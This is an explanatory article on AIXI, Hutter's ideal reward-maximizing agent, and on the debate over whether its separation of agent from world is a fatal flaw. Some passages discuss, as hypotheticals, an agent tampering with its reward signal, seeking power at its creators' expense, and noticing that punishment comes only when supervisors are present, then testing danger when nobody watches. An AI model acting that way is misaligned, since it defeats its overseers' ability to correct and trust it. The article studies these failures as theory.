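# Is AIXI's Cartesian dualism a fatal flaw? The dispute over universal agents that stand outside their world

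## What AIXI is and where it draws the line between agent and world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to define what a machine should do to collect as much reward as possible if it had unlimited computing power and started with no knowledge of its surroundings. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

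AIXI's definition places the agent outside its world. The agent sends actions to the world and receives percepts back, and nothing else passes between them. A real agent, such as a robot or a person, is a physical part of the world it acts on, and that world can heat, damage or alter the hardware that does the thinking. From 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that this difference makes AIXI the wrong ideal. They called the assumed separation of agent and world Cartesian dualism, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Much of the dispute is about what AIXI's formulas include and leave out.

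### The loop of actions and percepts

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. The percept consists of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is all the actions and percepts so far. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and action. It may depend on the whole history, its laws may change partway through, and it may contain people and other machines.

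Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes percepts on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter specifies that these work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". The environment therefore cannot access the agent's working memory, and the agent's calculations affect the environment only through the symbols it writes on the action tape.

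Hutter writes of an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but "embedded" here means only that the agent is connected to the environment through the two tapes they share. In the later dispute, an embedded agent is one that is physically part of the world it reasons about.

### Solomonoff induction

AIXI takes its way of learning from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s proposed a general method for continuing a sequence of symbols. The method considers every program that could have printed the sequence so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) has the formula in this form:

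$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $x$ is the sequence seen so far, $U$ is a universal machine (one that can run any program), $p$ is a program, and $|p|$ is its length in bits. The sum runs over all programs whose output begins with $x$. One can read $M(x)$ as the probability that $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when coin flips supply its program. A particular 3-bit program comes up with probability 1/8, and a particular 4-bit program with probability 1/16. Dividing $M(xb)$ by $M(x)$ gives the predicted probability that the next symbol is $b$.

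Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of all possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability that the sequence stops. A probability assignment with this gap is called a semimeasure. Solomonoff's $M$ is one, and it is equivalent to a weighted mixture of all semimeasures whose values a computer can approach from below. AIXI uses this description of $M$ as a mixture over hypotheses.

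Solomonoff induction owes its standing to a limit on its errors. For any deterministic computable sequence of zeros and ones, it makes fewer wrong predictions than a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, a result restated in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The choice of $U$ changes that length by at most a constant.

### From prediction to action

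Once an agent acts, the sequence includes its actions as well as its percepts. Hutter chose to predict only the percepts. Each hypothesis $\nu$ in AIXI's class assigns probabilities to percepts and takes the actions as free inputs. The notation $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ means the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$.

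Such a hypothesis is called a chronological semimeasure. It is chronological because a percept may depend on past and present actions but not on later ones. It is a semimeasure because, for any given actions, the probabilities of the next percept may sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter stress that it is "not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts". For example, if there are two possible actions and the environment never stops, the percept probabilities sum to 1 after each action, so the total over all pairs of action and percept is 2, while a joint distribution must sum to 1.

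A joint distribution requires a policy from outside the environment, and the environment doesn't restrict which policy is used. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that one can choose the actions uniformly at random, or from any other distribution, and recover the same environment afterwards.

AIXI mixes all these hypotheses into one:

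$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all chronological semimeasures whose values a computer can approach from below. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$, so every extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight. The result $\xi$ is the universal mixture. In 2003, Hutter used an equivalent version that sums $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over all programs $q$ that turn the given actions into the given percepts, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$.

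AIXI is the policy that earns the highest expected reward under this mixture. Written out for an agent that plans up to step $m$, its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

This is an expectimax formula, which alternates between taking a maximum and taking an expectation. It is easiest to read from the right. The innermost part adds up the rewards in one complete possible future and multiplies the total by that future's probability under $\xi$. Each sum over $e$ then averages over what the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action for the situation reached at that point. The outermost operation, "arg max", gives the action itself instead of its value. The past actions and percepts inside $\xi$ are fixed at their actual values. An agent without a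 final step $m$ needs a discounting scheme, which gives distant rewards less weight.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. It examines programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per action, keeps those that provably never overestimate their expected reward, and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Its running time per action is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$, far too long for practical use.

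### A one-step example

Suppose that only two environments are possible and that the agent acts once. Environment A has a 3-bit program and gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. Environment B has a 4-bit program and reverses these rewards. The raw weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ for A and $2^{-4}=1/16$ for B. Dividing each by their sum, 3/16, gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3.

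| | Weight | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A (3 bits) | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Environment B (4 bits) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent takes action 1. Then the percept arrives and the weights change by Bayes' rule, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write as

$$\text{new weight of }\nu = \text{old weight of }\nu\times\frac{\nu(e_t\mid \text{history},\,a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid \text{history},\,a_t)}$$

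If the reward is 1, environment A gave that percept a probability of 1 and the mixture gave it 2/3. A's weight therefore becomes 2/3 × 1 ÷ 2/3 = 1, and B's becomes 0. If the reward is 0, B's weight becomes 1 and A's becomes 0. The shift would be smaller with noise. If each environment gave its described reward only nine times in ten, a reward of 1 would raise A's weight from 2/3 to 18/19.

The nesting in the expectimax formula begins to matter when the agent has a second step. In the noiseless case, either first action reveals which environment is true, so the agent can count on a reward of 1 at the second step. Action 1 is then worth 2/3 + 1 and action 0 is worth 1/3 + 1. The extra 1 depends on the assumption that the agent will still be choosing at the second step and that the action it chooses will be the one sent to the environment.

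Neither hypothesis describes how the action is produced. The update rule includes the probability of the percept given the action, but no probability for the action itself. If the agent is a robot, the true environment is A, and a loose wire sends out 0 when the policy prescribed 1, the reward is 0 and the weight moves to A exactly as it would have if the policy had prescribed 0. Under a joint distribution over actions and percepts, the stray 0 would itself be evidence for any hypothesis that had made it likely. AIXI's hypotheses can't account for this evidence unless the fault leaves a trace in the percepts.

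The example also shows the limits of AIXI's optimality. A program's length depends on the universal machine, and on a machine that swapped the two lengths, the agent would begin with action 0. Here one percept is enough to correct a wrong first choice. Hutter describes a harsher pair of environments in which the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the right choice in one environment is the wrong choice in the other. No agent can do well in both without knowing beforehand which it is in. AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under the mixture, though many do better in some particular environment. Leike and Hutter found that even this average depends heavily on the machine. For any computable policy, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward does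 not fall too close to zero. There are therefore reasons unrelated to dualism to doubt that AIXI is the ideal agent.

### What "dualism" covers

Both sides of the dispute accept the dualist label. Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and repeat a comparison common in this literature. The agent is like someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing the player. The comparison is good, but it combines four assumptions that an agent could hold separately.

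One assumption is that agent and environment affect each other only through a fixed input-output channel of actions and percepts. This channel corresponds to the two shared tapes in Hutter's drawing. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) objects that a computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object. The world could change such an object, even severely, without the object perceiving the cause, and the object would change the world in ways it had not chosen. For example, a computer gives off heat regardless of what it prints.

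Another assumption is that nothing ever overwrites the policy. The inner "max" operations of the expectimax formula depend on this, because each one represents the agent choosing at a later step as well as it does now. Wyeth and Hutter put this sense of dualism first. The assumption can fail while the channel works exactly as designed, for instance if an engineer replaces the agent's software between two steps. A machine that leaks heat breaks the channel assumption, but its policy may stay untouched for years.

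AIXI's hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ also contains no exact description of a world with AIXI in it. The mixture $\xi$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, but the policy that maximizes reward under $\xi$ is harder to compute than anything in $\mathcal{M}$. A larger class can remove this limitation without changing the channel between agent and world. Meulemans and colleagues credit earlier work with a class large enough to include environments containing other agents of the same kind, but the agents in that work remain "decoupled", their term for an agent that treats its policy as separate from the world.

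The last assumption is that the agent's goal is to maximize reward. Reward is part of the percept, so AIXI maximizes a number on its own input tape, whatever state of the world produced it. Hutter recognized in 2003 that such an agent might tamper with its reward feedback, though he expected it to refrain where tampering would endanger its long-term survival. In a comment on Bensinger's essay, jimrandomh considered this choice of goal the unrecoverable mistake and thought the other problems could be fixed by defining the utility function over a model of the world, in which the agent could then find itself. Such an agent could still have a fixed channel to its surroundings.

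Writers on both sides often treat these assumptions as one. Bensinger lists three signs of AIXI's Cartesianism: immortalism (it cannot represent its own end), preference solipsism (its goal covers only its own inputs) and a lack of self-improvement. Preference solipsism comes from including the reward in the percept, whereas the failure to plan for changes to itself has more to do with the assumption that nothing overwrites its policy. On the other side, Genewein and colleagues attribute AIXI's inability to consider itself embedded solely to its absence from its own hypothesis class. If they were right, a larger class would fully solve the problem, but the work on decoupled agents used a larger class and still left the agents' policies outside the world.

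There are three positions on AIXI's dualism. Bensinger considers it a fatal flaw that disqualifies Solomonoff induction as a foundation for artificial intelligence, even with unlimited computing power. AIXI's defenders consider it a harmless idealization because an agent can learn from its percepts how its actions affect its own body. Hutter already expected that a robot rewarded for good work would maintain its hardware, provided that some built-in skills kept it going while it learned. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, consider the dualism a repairable defect and point to the embedded version of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues as the repair.

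## The argument that AIXI cannot think of itself as part of the world

Rob Bensinger set out the case against AIXI in a series of essays on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The series is about naturalized induction, the question of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains the agent itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had sketched the problem with AIXI in Facebook posts, and Bensinger developed the sketch into a full argument. The most complete version is *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in which Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, argues with "Rob B", who speaks for Yudkowsky and Bensinger.

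### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Any agent that people could build is a physical object inside the world it reasons about.
2. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and outputs percepts.
3. None of these hypotheses identifies the agent with a part of the world that the program describes.
4. More data or more computing power cannot supply a hypothesis that does.
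5. AIXI is therefore the wrong ideal for agents that people could build, even if computing power were unlimited.

Nobody in the dispute denies that real agents are physical, and the claim about programs that output percepts follows from AIXI's definition. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the missing hypothesis affects how well the agent does. Bensinger defended this assumption in the comments under the essay by distinguishing ignorance from bias. Every agent makes mistakes because it has seen too little. AIXI is treated as an ideal because it is supposed to make no other kind of mistake, but Bensinger argued that a physical AIXI would also start from a bad prior. He thought a designer might be able to correct this bias, even though no designer can eliminate ignorance completely.

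Xia's first defence is that AIXI only lacks data. Suppose engineers build AIXItl, the computable variant, and attach a scanner that moves over its transistors, writing a 0 or a 1 on the input tape according to each transistor's electrical state. In time the machine would learn which patterns in its hardware go with which events outside, and Xia thinks this is enough. Rob B replies that the scanner only gives the machine more percepts to predict. However good those predictions become, AIXI still plans as though its later actions will result from updating on its present memories, because that assumption is built into its formula. Its planning leaves out the possibility that a change to the scanned transistors might change the way it updates.

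### Cai and the bridge from the world to experience

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an earlier essay in the series, Bensinger used a simple imaginary agent called Cai to show what AIXI lacks. Cai receives colours in groups of four, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

Cai supposes that it is the black middle tile of a 3-by-3 grid and that the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Each tile is white, black or gray, and fixed laws determine how the tiles change from one moment to the next. To predict the next colours, Cai needs a physical hypothesis about the tiles and their laws. It also needs a bridge hypothesis, which links the tiles to the colours that Cai experiences. Bensinger gives two combinations that fit the data:

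| | Bridge from tiles to colours | Laws of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Black appears as cyan, white as yellow and gray as magenta | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile |
| Hypothesis B | The same, except that a gray tile to the north appears as cyan | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

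In the third group, the colour from the north is cyan. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile had turned black, while under Hypothesis B it was gray and only appeared as a black tile would. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours so far, but they differ on the corner tiles, which Cai can't see, and on which colours will come next.

Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge but Hypothesis B has the simpler laws, so Cai has to weigh the complexity of both parts. If Cai did not penalize complicated bridges, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of the apricot's atoms to some elaborate experience. If Cai accepted only the simplest bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences.

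Bridge hypotheses can also link an agent's experiences to its own hardware. An AI that put its transistors under a microscope would find positive and negative voltages, but it would still have to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* recommends that an agent treat these links as beliefs that it can revise in light of evidence, because its designers are not certain of them and its hardware may change. The alternative is a bridge axiom, a link that the designers fix in advance and no evidence can revise.

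Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program, and its bridge axiom is that its experience is whatever the program outputs. If a program prints a 3, the hypothesis predicts that AIXI will perceive a 3. AIXI can't consider whether perceiving a 3 is the same event as some pattern of bits inside the world that the program simulates. According to Bensinger, AIXI looks for the simplest program that could produce its sensory input, whereas a naturalized agent would look for the simplest lawful universe in which its data would be likely to arise.

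AIXI can nevertheless express much of what Cai believes. Its class contains one program for Hypothesis A and another for Hypothesis B. Each simulates the grid under that hypothesis's laws, then runs a short routine that turns the four neighbouring tiles into colours. The routine serves as a bridge. Its length counts towards the length of the whole program, and new percepts can shift weight from one routine to another. AIXI can therefore learn how the world produces its percepts despite the fixed axiom. But it lacks a bridge between hardware and thought, and no output routine can provide one, because the routine links parts of the simulated world to percepts, while the calculations by which AIXI weighs hypotheses and chooses actions stay outside the simulation. Each program receives the resulting actions as inputs.

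### How the world is and where the agent is in it

Cyan, a statistician who commented on *The Problem with AIXI*, objected that AIXI's programs can implement entire models of the universe, including states in which the agent does not exist. Bensinger agreed that AIXI could simulate human scientists who understand themselves as physical beings. But he distinguished physical hypotheses, about how the world is, from indexical hypotheses, about where in the world the thinker is. In his view, AIXI "can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis".

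In a laboratory with two identical robots, a complete description of the room, the robots and their movements would be a physical hypothesis. The claim "I am the robot on the left" is indexical, and someone could know the whole description without knowing whether that claim is true. With enough data, AIXI could tell which robot's camera supplies its percepts, because one program can simulate the laboratory and output what the left camera records, and another can do the same for the right camera. But neither program represents the further fact that AIXI's thinking happens in the left robot's processor.

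Another commenter, dankane, doubted that the further fact matters much. Suppose AIXI discovers a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's actions. AIXI could make a harmless change to BRAIN, watch the results and conclude that its actions reach the world only through BRAIN. Bensinger called the scenario reasonable but expected AIXI to treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and to experiment on it more freely than a person would on their own brain. Dankane answered that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence over its rewards if BRAIN broke, and so would have reason enough to be careful. On this account, a learned correlation can replace much of what self-knowledge does, provided AIXI learns it before doing serious damage.

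A correlation may be less useful for changes that AIXI has never undergone. People who have never taken a hallucinogen can study its effects on others and expect similar effects on themselves, because they believe that their brains work the same way. Bensinger argued that AIXI could know everything about those brains and still have no grounds for applying that knowledge to itself.

The commenter matheist proposed an experiment to test this. Several AIXItl machines share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each can read the others' percepts through a cable. The shortest program that accounts for everything one machine observes might then compute that machine's percepts in the same way as the others'. If so, the machine would expect anything that garbles the others' percepts to garble its own. Another commenter, cromulented, pointed out that AIXItl's hypothesis class does not contain a full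 model of AIXItl. That rules out an exact model of the other machines, but matheist's argument may need only a rough one, since people also generalize from one brain to another without an exact model of either.

### A naturalistic reasoner inside the mixture

The premise that more data cannot help is the weakest of the five. Xia argues that any naturalized reasoner someone builds will be a computer program, and that AIXI's class already contains every computable way of predicting percepts. If the naturalized reasoner predicts better than the alternatives, Bayes' rule will raise its weight until AIXI predicts as it does, so nobody would need to replace Solomonoff induction.

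Whether this works depends on how the weights change. Let $N$ be a naturalistic program, let $D$ be a dualist one, and let $h$ be the history so far. The weights that AIXI gives the two programs stand in the ratio

$$\frac{w(N\mid h)}{w(D\mid h)} = 2^{K(D)-K(N)}\times\frac{N(h)}{D(h)}$$

where $N(h)$ and $D(h)$ are the probabilities that the programs gave to the percepts in $h$, given the actions. Suppose $N$ is 20 bits longer than $D$. It then starts at odds of about one to a million. Every percept to which $N$ gave twice the probability that $D$ did doubles those odds, so 20 such percepts put the programs level. If both programs gave the same probability to every percept so far, however, the odds are still one to a million, no matter how long the history is.

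Bensinger's answer relies on programs that have agreed so far. Drastic changes to an agent's hardware are rare, and the most important ones may never have happened to it, so two programs can match on its whole history and differ only about what follows such a change. He claims that for every naturalistic program in the mixture, a simpler one reproduces its successes and then makes a non-naturalistic prediction. Even if the mixture contains a good reasoner, AIXI must still give that reasoner's predictions enough weight at the right moment. He remarks that someone who ran every possible program without weighing any of them would also be running a copy of Bensinger, but would gain nothing from it.

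Cyan doubted that the dualist programs are shorter. By the time AIXI has learned how the world works, its leading programs contain general laws. A program that predicts something special for AIXI's own hardware needs extra code to exempt that hardware from the laws. The commenter itaibn0 objected that every program with any weight must treat the hardware as special, since AIXI's percepts and actions depend on it. Cyan replied that this dependence is consistent with physics and AIXI can learn it from data, whereas the exemption is false.

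Cyan's argument works well for ordinary damage. If a program simulates a robot's camera and reads the percepts from the camera's circuit, it needs no further instructions to predict a worse picture when the simulated circuit overheats. A program that kept the picture clear would need an extra rule, so the program that makes the naturalistic prediction is shorter. Bensinger's claim is more plausible when the output routine has nothing sensible left to read, for example after the hardware is destroyed. Neither compared the lengths of actual programs, and which program is shorter can depend on the choice of universal machine.

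The commenter V_V described a way to bring AIXI's own actions into the simulated world. The programs AIXI considers include some that ignore its actions after a certain step and hand control to a simulated subroutine, AGENT. With such a program, AIXI could predict that dropping something heavy on AGENT would lower its rewards. V_V granted that AGENT could only be a computable approximation of AIXI, and asked how AIXI would come to weight such programs highly in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. People seem to manage this through inborn expectations and teaching, and V_V thought something similar could work for AIXI.

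These replies weaken the claim that none of AIXI's hypotheses identifies it with a part of the world. The claim is true if identification requires an exact model of AIXI, marked as the one doing the thinking, but doubtful if a rough model with the same practical consequences is enough. In that case the dispute is about what AIXI would learn, and how soon. Bensinger accepted a test of this kind, writing that if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one, his criticism is "very wrong".

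Xia also objects to the conclusion on the grounds that Bensinger has no rival theory to offer. Xia says that "Let's be more naturalistic" is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm". Rob B admits that nobody has shown that a prior over simple universes and simple bridges would give better results, but insists that AIXI would still be flawed. Xia answers that a flaw no agent can avoid is not much of a flaw. As evidence that an agent can avoid it, Rob B points out that people do not drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan countered that small children would make exactly this kind of mistake if adults were not watching them. Bensinger conceded that a naturalized design might be necessary but not sufficient. The human example is weak evidence for his diagnosis, because people who avoid such mistakes also have inborn fears and have had years of supervision.

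### Caring only about the reward channel

The charge of preference solipsism, that AIXI's goal covers only its own inputs, is independent of whether AIXI can locate itself in the world. An agent could know exactly which machine it is and still care only about its reward signal, or it could care about the welfare of strangers without knowing where it is.

The worry predates Bensinger's essays. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) analyses agents whose utility depends only on their sequence of perceptions, and describes this as perhaps its most philosophically questionable assumption. It likens the assumption to supposing that people care about their perception of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves.

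Early proposals replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function. In *universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong writer called Anja compared the reward to bars on a screen. AIXI acts to make the bars as high as possible but can't connect them to any pattern in the environment. Anja proposed a function that gives a value to every possible future history. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, pointed out that such a function still depends on what the agent can see and leaves out what is going on outside it, so the agent could still gain by tampering with its input. Mennen therefore proposed a version of AIXI whose utility function applies to the environment.

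Jimrandomh's comment on *The Problem with AIXI* explains why it matters whether a utility function is defined over an agent's inputs or its environment. Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep people safe, but the utility function can only take camera images. If the function scores the images directly, a film of safe people scores as high as people who are actually safe. If it first infers from the images whether anyone is in danger, it needs a system of induction separate from the agent's. A utility function over the agent's world model avoids both problems, because the agent already learns to infer the state of the world from the images.

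Defining utility over AIXI's world models is difficult because the models are arbitrary programs. One program might track every atom in a room and another only people and furniture, yet both could predict the same images. A utility function that values people must identify them in either program. The commenter Houshalter asked how any function could assign a sensible value to the state of an arbitrary Turing machine, and matheist observed that the agent has immediate access only to its perceptions. Jimrandomh accepted that defining the right function is hard but considered this a legitimate problem, unlike the confusion caused by defining utility on a sensory channel.

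A rigorous theory of AIXI with general goals came from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. One of their reasons was the concern that a reward-maximizing AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. In their version the environment need not send rewards at all. A utility function $u$ gives a value to each history of actions and percepts, and the agent follows the policy

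$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\int u\,dP_{\xi^{\pi}}$$

Here $P_{\xi^{\pi}}$ is the probability distribution over whole histories that results when policy $\pi$ interacts with the universal mixture $\xi$. The integral is the average utility under that distribution. The usual discounted sum of rewards is one possible choice of $u$.

Some utility functions leave the agent without an optimal policy. Suppose its utility is $1-1/t$ if it first takes action 1 at step $t$, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step before acting always gives higher utility, but waiting forever gives none. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function $u$ to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous $u$.

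The theory also needs a way to value histories that break off, because AIXI's hypotheses may stop producing percepts. One option is to treat the break as the agent's death and assign a utility to the finite history. Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues. They then use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that assumes the worst possible continuation.

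Whether a break in the interaction is treated as death or as ignorance can reverse the agent's decision. In one example environment, action 1 earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. If a break means death and no further reward, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the agent should choose action 1. If a break means ignorance about what follows, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

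This work frees AIXI from the reward signal but doesn't give it a goal about the world in jimrandomh's sense. The function $u$ applies to actions and percepts, so a robot that values histories in which its camera shows a tidy room gets the same utility from a photograph of a tidy room held in front of the lens. A designer could write $u$ to infer from the whole history whether the room is really tidy, but that would put a second system of induction inside the utility function.

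## Can AIXI learn that it can be destroyed?

Bensinger's charge of immortalism, that AIXI cannot represent its own end, goes back to Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He argued that neither can represent an outside event that changes how it computes. Fox dates the remark to March 2008 in *Anvil Problem*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment. A 2012 book chapter by Fox and Roman Yampolskiy has a milder version, in which AIXI would not care that an anvil was about to fall on it.

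Suppose AIXI runs on a processor in a robot's head. The robot has never suffered serious damage, and an anvil is within its reach. If it drops the anvil on its head, the processor breaks, and AIXI receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. AIXI has to compare the reward it expects after dropping the anvil with the reward it expects after leaving it alone.

Yudkowsky's remark combines three claims: that AIXI cannot represent its own death, that it cannot predict that its rewards will stop, and that it will destroy itself. An agent could expect its rewards to stop without understanding that its thinking would stop too, and that would be reason enough to leave the anvil alone. Even an agent that expected its rewards to continue might leave the anvil alone because it could earn more by doing something else. Houshalter, a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that AIXI does not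 believe its input can ever stop but does not necessarily drop the anvil.

The phrase "just to see what happens" also overstates AIXI's curiosity. AIXI experiments only when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by experimenting. An anonymous specialist, one of three AIXI researchers whose comments Bensinger made public, observed that AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational. It will drop the anvil only if hypotheses that predict more reward after the blow outweigh those that predict less.

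### Training AIXI to avoid danger

In the dialogue, Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the blow. Rob B thinks AIXI would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had learned that its camera lens gets gritty, it might even expect a clearer view without the lens. Xia answers that AIXI will have noticed that its actions achieve less when its motor is dead, so it should want to protect its body. Rob B replies that AIXI might expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy once its clumsy body is gone. AIXI can consider that hypothesis, but its experience of faulty motors doesn't support it.

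Xia also proposes training AIXI's behaviour without changing its beliefs. A supervisor lowers the reward a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and raises it as AIXI backs away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI then avoids both dangers without any notion of death. Rob B objects that some dangers give no warning. Supervisors can train a cancer-curing robot to avoid all cliffs, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal.

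This training also teaches AIXI to predict its supervisors instead of the danger. If a hazard is so unusual that the supervisors would overlook it, AIXI will correctly expect no punishment. It may also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. If it then tests the cliff when nobody is there, it will find that it isn't punished. Small punishments might not outweigh a guess that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. Xia suggests punishments that grow as AIXI nears the edge, so that it learns to expect an enormous one past the edge. Rob B estimates that this final punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect, and avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI did.

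The commenter Peterdjones thought that imperfect training would be good enough, since an AIXI that destroys itself is "only a waste of money". Bensinger answered that such a machine would need a lot of improvised supervision, which would limit its ability to outperform people.

Xia's other proposals change what AIXI believes:

- AIXI could treat the final step of its planning as death. But its programmers choose that step in advance, and an accident can happen sooner.
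- The designers could delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death. They would then have to list every sequence of camera images that might come just before a fatal accident.
- AIXI could begin its existence in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Rob B replies that such a false belief would probably distort AIXI's other beliefs, and that AIXI might eventually test it and find it false.

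These objections are convincing against using training or deception in place of knowledge. They matter much less if AIXI can infer from ordinary evidence that a fall would end its rewards.

### Programs that come to an end

Xia next suggests adding a third symbol, 2, to the zeros and ones in AIXI's percepts, to stand for death. Rob B points out that the label changes nothing, because AIXI could still predict more zeros and ones after a 2. Xia therefore removes every hypothesis in which anything other than a 2 follows a 2. Xia then says one might as well drop the symbol and allow programs that halt, since a program that stops supplying experiences closely resembles a body that stops computing them.

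Rob B objects that AIXI would assign such an ending too low a probability, because some shorter program reproduces the same past percepts and predicts that percepts will continue. Xia replies that a Solomonoff inductor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 could well predict 2 and then zeros forever. Rob B answers that a lifetime of percepts looks nothing like this series, since every run of zeros so far has been followed by a 1 and every punishment has ended. He compares AIXI to a person whose toaster has burned and cut them in bizarre ways all morning. That person would expect more injuries, but would hardly conclude that the next attempt to make toast will end the universe.

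Even if Rob B is right about the lengths, AIXI would recklessly underestimate the danger of death, but not ignore it. Suppose that the program that halts at the cliff is 10 bits longer than the one that carries on, and that both fit AIXI's whole history. The odds against death are then 1,024 to 1. If AIXI expects 50 units of reward from staying where it is, the risk of death lowers its expected reward from jumping by about 50/1,024, or 0.05 units. It will jump only if it expects to gain more than that by surviving the fall.

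The claim about lengths is also open to doubt. Cole Wyeth, a universal-AI researcher at the University of Waterloo, pointed out in a comment that standard AIXI considers histories that end even if its class contains no halting programs, because some programs loop forever without producing further output. Wyeth added that the probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but it could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

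A program can end this way without any extra code. For example, it might simulate the robot's laboratory and print a symbol each time the simulated camera sends a signal. Once a simulated anvil crushes the camera, the program waits forever for the next signal. It needs no halt instruction, while a program that kept printing would need an extra rule for what to print. Another program might read a fixed memory cell at every tick of a clock and print zeros after the cell loses power. Which of these is shortest depends on the universal machine, so Rob B's argument does not hold for every way of writing the program.

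Bensinger also objected in the comments that a halting program does not describe a world without AIXI and is "more a prediction about how Everything (including AIXI) could come to an end". The program that waits for the camera is a counterexample, because while it waits it can keep simulating the laboratory after AIXI's percepts have ended. Cyan thought an agent needs even less. Cyan could not imagine what it is like not to exist, but knew that a dead Cyan would no longer learn or act, and believed this was all an AI needed to know.

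The anonymous specialist denied that the end of percepts matters. An agent that receives no more observations is in much the same position as one that sees "black" forever and gets a fixed reward, which might be neutral or the worst possible. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable version of this. The specialist granted that AIXI might not learn that the anvil is harmful before dropping it, but thought the same is true of any agent that has to learn.

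### An agent that loses some of its machines

Any such agent has difficulty getting evidence about its own destruction without being destroyed. The commenter itaibn0 described a case in which AIXI could get this evidence. A single AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places, which share all their data. Its percept at each step combines the readings of all their sensors, with a blank for any sensor that has failed. Whenever the agent loses a machine, it receives no more data from that place and can no longer act there. After a few such losses, it could infer by ordinary induction that losing every machine would leave it with only blanks and no influence on anything.

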